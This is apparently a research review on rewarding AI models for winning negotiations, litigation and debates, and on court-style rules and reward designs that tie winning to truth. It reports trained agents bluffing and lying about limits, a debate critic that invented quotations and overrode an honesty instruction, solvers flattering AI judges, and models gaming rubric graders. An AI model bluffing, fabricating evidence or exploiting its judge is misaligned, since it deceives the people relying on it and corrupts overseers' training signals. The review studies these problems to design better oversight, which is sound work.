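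The buyer could also have offered $30 and said nothing about its limit. The reward gave it no reason to prefer silence to a bluff, or a bluff to a more serious lie. Researchers could easily count these bluffs and lies, because the software already records each agent's true limits and private reasoning.

Bargaining for one side can also prevent sales that would benefit both. The trained seller lost some sales like this when the researchers tested it with five more varied buyers. It made a sale in 71% of negotiations, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1, but earned more overall because its prices were higher.

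### A hotel negotiator with rules against overpromising

Alibaba's travel company, Fliggy, has tried to put some limits on persuasion into the reward itself. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, describe a model that talks to hotel managers and tries to get them to lower their room prices. Its reward starts with a score from a preference model, which learned from 6,632 examples what good negotiators say. An AI judge and a set of programmed checks then adjust this score:

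total = preference score × (1 + E/100)

E runs from −100 to 100 and combines the results of the judge and the checks. The company's rules forbid invented business relationships and unrealistic promises, such as guaranteed extra bookings.

Suppose a persuasive message has a preference score of 2. If it follows the rules perfectly, its reward is 4. If it breaks them as badly as possible, its reward is 0, but it can't become negative. The rules can therefore cancel the reward for persuasion without turning it into a penalty. That still discourages rule-breaking if most messages score above zero. (For negative preference scores, the printed formula punishes a message more for following the rules, the opposite of what the text describes, so it probably contains a mistake.)

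Following these rules also doesn't make a model honest. In one training example, the preferred reply told a hotel that "Nearby hotels are lowering prices." According to its instructions, the model had only the target price and the current price, so it had no basis for this claim. In another example, the rule protected the company's secrets. The rejected reply revealed that 105 yuan was the company's target price, and the preferred reply suggested 105 yuan without identifying it as the target.

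Three experts rated the trained model's replies in 30 real conversations at 4.63 out of 5 on average, up from 3.43 before training. Zhuang and colleagues also report how often the model gave an excellent reply and how many known failures it fixed, but not how often it overpromised or made something up. We therefore cannot tell whether the combined reward made the model more truthful than a reward for persuasion alone would have.

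### Raising the other side's costs in a lawsuit

A litigant can also gain by making the case too expensive for the other side to continue. LegalSim, Badhe's simulation of litigation, produced sequences of moves that followed its rules but served mainly to wear down the opponent in this way. In one, an agent alternates between settlement offers and document requests that raise the opponent's costs. Each request is modest enough to avoid a penalty.

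This reward directly encouraged such tactics, so the result doesn't show that a reward for winning alone would teach them. Each unit of burden on the opponent added 0.20 to the reward, and 25 units added as much as the bonus for winning.

Even so, the trained agent averaged about 1.1 on Badhe's exploitation score, compared with about 11 for GPT-4o choosing moves without such training and 24 for a simple hand-written strategy. The score combines the opponent's costs relative to the agent's own, the burden imposed, pressure to settle weak cases and compliance with the rules. Because it includes the ratio of the two sides' fees, an agent that spends almost nothing can score very high. But the results don't support the idea that training made the agent unusually exploitative.

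The published averages don't support Badhe's claim that stricter penalties from the judge reliably reduced exploitation. As the judge's tendency to impose sanctions rose from 0.10 to 0.90, the average score went from 24.6 to 25.7, a change well within the margin of error.

To find out what a reward for winning teaches by itself, someone would have to retrain the agent with only the bonus for the result and compare its moves with the original agent's. If the retrained agent still buried its opponents in document requests, that would be evidence that the simulated court rewards the tactic.

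## Does an opposing advocate keep a trained model honest?

The models that learned to sell, campaign and haggle had no opponent with a reason to expose their false claims to a judge. Debate adds such an opponent. Researchers first tested whether this helps the judge, and more recently whether it changes what a model learns.

### Early debate experiments

Most of the early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, skilled human debaters argued over questions about a short story that the judge couldn't read. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, but when GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results from AI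 debaters, which had a tool that marked genuine quotations from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers also had models write several versions of an argument and keep the most persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

In both experiments the judge lacked the story, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge quotations from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, including some in mathematics and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not made judges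 significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that judges became more accurate after a model was trained in debates against itself. But the debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether facing an opponent makes a model's own answers more accurate.

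### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

A Google DeepMind study from August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that directly on competition mathematics. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy but kept it out of the debate training.

In each round, a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class reasons privately and writes a solution. The same model, acting as a critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that isn't trained, then reads both and judges whether the final answer is correct. It judges each exchange eight times. If six of those judgments favor the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updates the model in both roles, so it learns both to solve problems and to attack solutions.

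The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup imitates a developer using an older model to train a newer one. For comparison, the researchers trained one solver without a critic and another on the answer key.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
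| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and the verifiable one:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

A gain of two points is small. It probably matters more that accuracy held steady after its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there. The judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable as training went on without a critic, but adding one kept them reliable for much longer.

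The solver trained without a critic learned some crude tricks. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included comments that imitated the judge or a critic. It also took on an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver trained with a critic didn't develop the same set of tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally claimed the problem was at fault.

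Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell faster after that peak.

The researchers also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about its usual level with or without a critic. Apparently, the solver could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to.

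The evidence for the critic's benefit comes from four runs with a critic, three without and one with the answer key. The four critic runs used different word limits or prompts but gave similar results. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but notes that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch went towards improving solutions, so slower training could explain part of the delay before the solver exploited the judge.

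### What the critic learned

The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right. In one version, it was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions and not mislead the judge. Early in training, this critic often conceded that a solution was correct. But the reward for winning overrode its instructions, and by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack.

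Some of its objections were sound, such as one pointing out a step the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, for instance whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. According to the researchers' blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy then collapsed. They got their results only after capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge. However, a cap may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error that needs more than 150 words.

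The critic behaved worse in front of a weaker judge. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The critic then made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and easily swayed the judge.

Letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of this. With a reply, the solver trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge. Fluet and Lanzi's theory of re-examination predicts such a benefit. But the replies were full of capital letters, bold type and accusations, so the extra turn improved the verdicts without making the exchange more honest.

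The blog post compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. It accepts that the critic may lie, because only the solver's first answer would be kept. That is reasonable for a developer who wants a model that is better at maths, but a law firm would use the model as an advocate with an assigned side, which is the critic's role. On this evidence, training against an opponent can make a model more accurate when it chooses its own answer, while also teaching it to exaggerate and bluff when it is assigned a side.

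In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the *correct* verdict. The critic improved only slowly. It learned much more readily when it just had to say whether a solution was right, so it could recognise the truth but had trouble persuading the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind. If that is typical, rewarding advocates for correct verdicts won't help much until the judges improve.

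### Similar experiments, different results

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on math problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh, baseless criticisms, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In the longer version of their debate, the critic would agree with the solution at first, then denounce it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

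The solver could still improve because training compares its attempts with one another. Suppose a judge under the critic's influence accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn more reward on average, which is the condition Rad and colleagues derived for learning to go in the right direction. So a critic that persuades the judge to reject good solutions may do less harm than a solver that persuades it to accept bad ones, provided the judge doesn't end up rejecting everything.

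*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also points out that Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems before training began. The DeepMind researchers think this is why Wells's team had to hold it back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's solver and critic both had more left to learn. Wells and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so chance may also account for some of the contrast.

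Researchers can also imitate training without changing the model. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. They then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the one of several solutions that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. When the judge also saw a critique, the selected solutions were more often correct.

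Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference, including on formal proofs and visual puzzles. Letting the solver reply helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

Because this method involves no training, a difference in learning rates can't explain the critic's benefit, which supports DeepMind's interpretation of its result. But Gould and colleagues used only 28 problems in their main analysis, too few to detect a small effect. Their method also treats each problem separately, so it can't show a critic discovering a trick that works on all of them. A solver in training, by contrast, has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. This difference may be why Gould and colleagues found no benefit from a stronger critic, whereas in DeepMind's preliminary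 runs a critic that never learned was no better than none.

The prover-estimator protocol, which theorists designed to stop debaters from hiding flaws in complicated arguments, has done badly in an early test. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. Both started from a Llama model with only one billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The estimator was also trained to match labels from a stronger AI model instead of playing against the prover for reward, as it does in the original protocol. The failure suggests that a strategy that wins in theory may be hard to learn, but it provides little evidence about how the protocol would work with capable models.

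### When a critic helps the judge

A critic is useful only if it can point out something the judge wouldn't have noticed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model argued for its own answer without a critic.

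They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer scores poorly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
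|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

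In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the two that didn't improve, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

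Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the successful pairs, it accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, while rejecting about as many correct answers as before. A reward based on these verdicts would therefore favor correct answers over bluffing more strongly. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent advocate didn't produce the same improvement, so the benefit didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

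With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the critic's advantage from the general ability of the models. Their June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge. They also didn't train a model on the verdicts. A critic that gives honest opinions because nobody has trained it to win may be more useful than one trained for weeks to sway the judge.

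### Human judges and AI judges

Debate may work better on people than on the AI models that would replace them as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

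| Judge and protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% (could be chance) |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who read debates started ten points lower in accuracy than those in the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. Even after the debate, their accuracy was less than eight points better than a coin flip. With one debater arguing for each statement, the honest one would win 57.6% of the time and the other 42.4%, a difference of about 15 points. A model trained on such verdicts would have some incentive to argue for the truth, but it could also win more often by getting better at defending falsehoods.

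Judges who were confident after the debate were right more often. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. A developer could reward the model only when the judge is confident, which would help at first. But the model would then be rewarded for making judges feel sure, so their confidence might soon stop being a good sign that they are right.

Of the five commercial AI models that served as judges, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly when the researchers did not assign it beliefs. All three small open models got worse, though only Gemma's decline was statistically significant. The commercial models already chose the correct statement at least 84% of the time, so a debate could correct few errors and might introduce new ones. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold particular beliefs, half of them false, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%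 after debates and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. An instruction to believe something is a poor imitation of a person's conviction, so these figures are hard to compare with the human ones.

### Panels of judges

Groups of people did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion didn't improve accuracy in the groups that talked after reading the debate, where 63.0% of individual answers were correct before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

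Voting did not significantly help panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. Requiring three copies to agree on a verdict lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion among seven judges drawn from five models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

In seven-judge panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave in to the majority 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels that mixed different models, they gave in 11.1% of the time when right and 27.8% when wrong. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the variety of models may not be the only reason those panels did better.

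The debaters in this experiment could not adapt to the panel. In Zhou's experiments, a model that could adapt learned to get a mixed panel to accept more wrong answers, so variety among the judges is only a partial defence.

### AI judges in close appeals

The hardest legal cases have no known correct answer against which to check the judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, that had divided the human judges. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, then received the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates.

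The researchers chose at random which advocate argued for which side. A judge that paid no attention to the quality of the advocacy would therefore let each advocate win about half the time. For two advocates with m₁ and m₂ wins in n contests, they define the judge's persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the result is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25, meaning its win rate is 25 percentage points above an even split.

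Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The most persuasive advocate beat the least persuasive between 63% and just over 90% of the time. All four advocates were commercial models not trained specifically to win these cases. Human lawyers also affect verdicts, but figures for them aren't comparable with these because these cases were designed to be close.

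A high score shows that advocacy swayed the judge, but not that the judge made a mistake. Experienced judges had disagreed about each of these appeals, so either verdict may be defensible. A good judge should also change their mind when an advocate raises a strong point they had missed. Some of the sway seems to have come from such points. When Suttle and Lillis gave one of two identical advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, that advocate won more often than the other in all eight comparisons, though the effect was small.

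A low persuadability score doesn't prove good judgement either, because a judge that decides almost at random gives neither advocate an advantage. GPT-5 nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, had the lowest average persuadability, but it changed its verdict 58% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two arguments. It also abandoned its original view in 82% of trials after seeing only an argument for the other side. GPT-5.1 was a little more persuadable when it heard both sides, but it changed its view in fewer than 20% of the one-sided trials, which suggests that it had formed its own view.

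Even the most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its verdict in 11% of trials when the order changed. A developer could remove much of this inconsistency by running each case in both orders. The effect of the advocate would remain, and a reward for winning would strengthen it. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on legal questions with settled answers to find out whether the stronger effect made verdicts better or worse.

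### Does competition favour the truth?

Khan and colleagues found that the same model was more persuasive when defending the correct answer than when defending a wrong one, and that this advantage grew as they selected for more persuasive arguments. If this also holds during training, rewarding a model for winning would increasingly favor honesty. But their debaters could prove what the story said with verified quotations, which a liar could not forge. In DeepMind's experiment with the weakened judge, the critic could and did invent quotations.

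Reedi's bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, makes a different argument for competition. He had AI models debate in front of an AI judge and used an evolutionary search to find the prompts that won. He reports that prompts optimised for persuasion can work better on new questions than prompts optimised for true answers, which tend to overfit. This could be because debaters facing an opponent need arguments that stand up to criticism, rather than shortcuts that suit the practice questions. The search changed only the prompts, so the result is weak evidence about what RL would do to the model itself.

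DeepMind's study found a similar pattern. Rewards from the AI judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key did, and the difference grew when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data. They drew a less encouraging conclusion, that convincing or fooling a judge is easier to generalise than mathematics. The same trick may work on a judge whatever the problem, while each type of problem needs its own mathematical skill. Higher rewards on new problems are therefore a good sign only if accuracy also rises. In the main experiment, the answer key still produced the most accurate solver on new problems, despite its larger gap between training and test problems.

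An earlier experiment by Carro and colleagues found that, on subjective questions, AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. This favours the truth only when the model's beliefs are true, since a mistaken model would argue more persuasively for its mistake. A legal model with an assigned client would have this advantage only when it happened to believe the client.

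## Which court rules and reward designs could tie winning to being right?

An opponent keeps a model honest only as far as the judge can tell sound objections from unsound ones. Courts have long dealt with fallible judges and partisan advocates, so they limit what each side may show, hide and say. Developers could build similar limits into training or stop basing the reward on the outcome alone.

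### Keeping misleading evidence out

US federal courts normally admit any evidence that makes a fact in dispute even slightly more or less probable. But Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge exclude such evidence when dangers such as "unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury" substantially outweigh its value as proof. For example, a photograph of a murder victim may be weak evidence of who the killer was but still make jurors angry enough to convict. The rule is a defence against judge hacking because it stops advocates from exploiting jurors' predictable mistakes.

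Excluding misleading evidence works only when the court recognises that it is misleading. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 147 people whom US officials cleared in 2024, and 42 of those cases (29%) involved false or misleading forensic evidence. These are all cases that went wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often judges keep such evidence out.

In training, a developer could penalise certain kinds of argument or have a mediator remove them before the judge reads the rest. Using a mediator has the advantage that an argument the judge never sees can't earn any reward. If an AI judge does see something it shouldn't, the developer can always start a fresh copy, whereas jurors can't forget a remark on request. The word limit on critiques in DeepMind's debate training was a crude exclusion rule of this kind, and the training failed without it.

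The rules of evidence are an uncertain guide, though, because some of them, such as lawyer–client privilege, serve purposes other than finding the truth. Most exclusion rules aim at accuracy, but the people who wrote them may have been wrong about what misleads jurors, and AI judges have different weaknesses, such as sensitivity to the order of the arguments. Unlike a court, a developer can show an AI judge the same questions with and without a certain kind of argument, check its answers against an answer key, and exclude that kind of argument only if it makes the judge less accurate.

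### Making advocates disclose and tell the truth

*Disclosure duties* are meant to stop a party from withholding a decisive fact. Each side in a civil suit can demand documents from the other, and US prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the accused. Officials failed to disclose such evidence in 95 of the 147 exonerations (65%). UC Irvine's *government misconduct cause most wrongful convictions* reports a figure of 44% from an earlier Registry study. The duty is hard to enforce because the defence can't complain about a document it doesn't know exists.

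Developers can detect omissions more easily than courts can, because their software can record every file a model opens. A second model could read the same files, list the facts that hurt the first model's case and check whether the first model disclosed them. Nobody seems to have tested a penalty for such omissions on a model trained to win. A simpler remedy is to give both sides the same files.

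*Penalties for perjury* deter an outright lie only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain from lying. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a lie raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the court detects 5% of lies, the penalty must be more than 4. If a program checks every citation and detects 80%, a penalty just above 0.25 is enough. Courts are often closer to the 5% case. Perjury or another false accusation played a part in 106 of the 147 exonerations (72%), and in 39 cases an official had committed perjury.

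*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a mild version of this rule. Its instructions warned AI debaters that the judge would penalize unsupported claims or misrepresented evidence, and told them to answer the judge's questions in whatever way best supported their argument. Training can override instructions, as it did with DeepMind's "Honest Broker" critic. A penalty in the reward itself should last longer, although the model may learn to tell lies that the checker misses.

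*The duty of candour* goes further than the ban on perjury. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers may not knowingly make false statements to a court, and they must point out binding legal authority that directly contradicts their case if the other side hasn't. They don't normally have to volunteer damaging facts, because the opponent is supposed to find them. But when the opponent is absent from a hearing, lawyers must tell the judge all the material facts they know, including damaging ones.

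This exception suits approvals, where usually nobody argues against the applicant. Lawyers' compliance is hard to measure because a successful breach stays hidden. The Registry identified dishonesty in court by prosecutors in eight of the 2024 cases.

AI training has a partial counterpart to such court rules. In *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues trained AI judges to prefer legal answers that are faithful to the documents, complete, legally correct, and explicit when the documents don't settle the question. These judges scored up to 25.5 percentage points higher than general-purpose ones, with the clearest gains when the documents were insufficient. These results come from testing the judges themselves, and a model trained to score well with them might still learn to exploit their weaknesses.

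### Neutral experts, reasons and appeals

A *court-appointed expert* has no client to please, which removes the partisan bias and the shopping for favourable opinions described earlier. US federal judges can appoint one but seldom do. In a survey the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about one judge in five had ever done so.

A neutral AI expert could examine the evidence for the judge. But as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* points out, that AI would need an incentive to seek the truth, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve. A developer could train the expert on questions with known answers and hope that it stays accurate on the rest. The expert would also have to convince the judge. DeepMind's critic learned to recognise correct solutions much more easily than it learned to persuade the judge of them.

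Training on a verdict alone rewards every sentence of a winning brief equally. The written reasons in a *reasoned judgment* can show which arguments mattered and let other people check them. US juries rarely give reasons, and judges who do may be justifying a conclusion they reached on other grounds.

AI judges have a similar weakness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined the reasons its judges gave when they accepted wrong answers. For two pairs of models on programming problems, 92% to 100% of these mistakes involved shortcuts. Most often, the judge restated the advocate's claims as if that counted as checking them. On visual puzzles, the judge typically accepted the advocate's rule and reworked the advocate's examples without trying the rule on the test itself. A judge that must commit to its own answer first can't take this shortcut so easily.

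*Appeals* are meant to correct a trial court's mistakes, but they catch legal and procedural errors better than factual ones, because appeal courts mostly defer to the trial court on the facts. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied convicted people whom DNA tests later cleared. Before the tests, appeal courts had reversed 14% of their convictions, about the same rate as in comparable cases without DNA tests, so the appeals had done little to pick out the innocent.

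During training, a stronger AI judge can re-score work that the training judge has already scored. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this every 20 training steps, using a judge from a different model family. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score falls, that is a warning sign a developer can use to decide when to stop training. The size of the gap between the scores means little, since one judge may simply be stricter. The check fails if the same trick fools both judges, as the invented refusals did in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment.

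### Rewarding the parts of a good answer

Rubric rewards replace one overall judgement with a checklist written for each question. In the version by Gunjal and colleagues, an AI judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

r = (sum of weight × mark) / (sum of weights)

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood. The two essential criteria are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 units over the first four hours. Three other criteria are important, one is optional, and one is a "pitfall", an error to avoid. With weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, the total is 5.3. An answer that got the dose wrong but met every other criterion would earn 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A checklist can therefore give a high mark to an answer that might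 harm the patient.

Rubrics still worked better than asking a judge for a score out of ten. Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model both ways and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The model scored 23.9% after training on plain scores and 35.9% after training on rubrics. Much of the gain came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. The model scored 31.7% when the judge giving plain scores could see a reference answer, and 32.0% when the rubrics were written without reference answers. HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, so it may miss faults that rubrics in general miss.

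Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such faults. They trained models on medical and science questions and had three stronger models re-mark the answers. At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share of them, weighted by importance, all three stronger models rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

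Stronger and weaker judges made similar mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted a remark on the right topic in place of the right claim.

The rubrics were incomplete, so a better judge did not solve the problem. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

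Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics' weighting as a reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something in an answer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had met the same difficulty, since removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up once.

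They also found a warning sign that can be measured without a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without it. The model's answers with and without the rubric grew more alike as it learned what the rubric required. With the weak judge, this convergence stalled or reversed at about the time the stronger models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

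Several groups have proposed ways to fix rubric-based rewards. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step, so the checklist varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric in response to the model's errors and gives separate credit for supporting claims with evidence. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes research in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. For a legal brief, a program could check the dates and citations, while the rubric is used to grade the reasoning.

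### Rewarding each legal issue

A reasoned judgment can supply the rubric. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to turn 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees of issues. In one case, a family sues an insurer after a man's death. The claim for payment is at the top of the tree. Below it is whether the policy covers the death, which depends on whether the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depends on whether the man died from choking or from an existing illness.

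A model reads the facts and predicts the court's order. It earns five points for the correct order, up to two for mentioning the issues the court considered, and up to three for reaching the court's conclusions on them. Two groups of lawyers agreed closely when they marked the same answers with these scoring trees.

Lee and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter model on this score, and another copy on the final order alone. The average score on 300 test cases rose from 4.02 before training to 4.77 with the issue-by-issue reward and 4.31 with the reward for the order alone. The model trained only on the final order even predicted fewer orders correctly than the one trained on the issues. This is probably because partial credit distinguishes between attempts that all reach the wrong order, while a reward for the order alone scores them the same and gives the model nothing to learn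 from.

The result is promising but rests on one training run for each reward. Half of the issue-by-issue score still came from the final order, so the experiment did not test rewarding reasoning alone. After training, the model also mentioned fewer issues. Lee and colleagues think it learned to avoid subtle issues because a mistake on one could lead it to the wrong conclusion on a larger one. An advocate with the same habit might leave out the hardest part of a case.

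Both models also predicted the court's decisions rather than trying to persuade it. They worked from facts taken from the finished judgment, so the court had already decided which evidence to believe. If a model instead argued to a judge and was rewarded for each issue it won, it could still learn to mislead the judge on each one.

### Letting a program check the law

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose computing part of the reward without a judge. A language model would translate a statute into a program in a formal language for law. A separate checker would then look for contradictions and gaps, and run the program on worked examples from legal commentaries. A translation would earn full reward if it was well formed and passed the tests, partial reward if it was well formed but failed, and no reward otherwise.

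Automatic checking suits rules that work like arithmetic. Under German law, for example, a one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that falls on a weekend or public holiday. A program can check the answer for every possible date, and persuasive wording won't change the result.

Other legal questions depend on words that no program can apply by itself. The US Congress can regulate some activities because they substantially affect trade between states, and one of the five factors in that test is whether the activity is "economic in nature". The checker could confirm that an argument covers all five factors in the right order, but not that it gets any of them right. Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent gradually settles such questions. For example, after the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that Congress could ban home-grown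 medical marijuana, lower courts no longer had to decide whether growing it was economic. But new kinds of activity will keep raising new questions.

The program may also encode the wrong rule, in which case the checker will confirm wrong answers. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this gap but still call the reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense". That seems too strong, because a model could learn to write programs that pass the available tests but misstate the law in cases the tests don't cover. The checker also can't resolve disputed facts, such as whether a letter arrived on 31 January. Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared their design with ordinary legal AI, so its benefits for training are still only predicted.

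### Predicting the outcome instead of winning it

A developer can also reward a model for saying how likely each side is to win. If the model gives a probability p and the outcome y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a suitable reward is

R = 1 − (p − y)²

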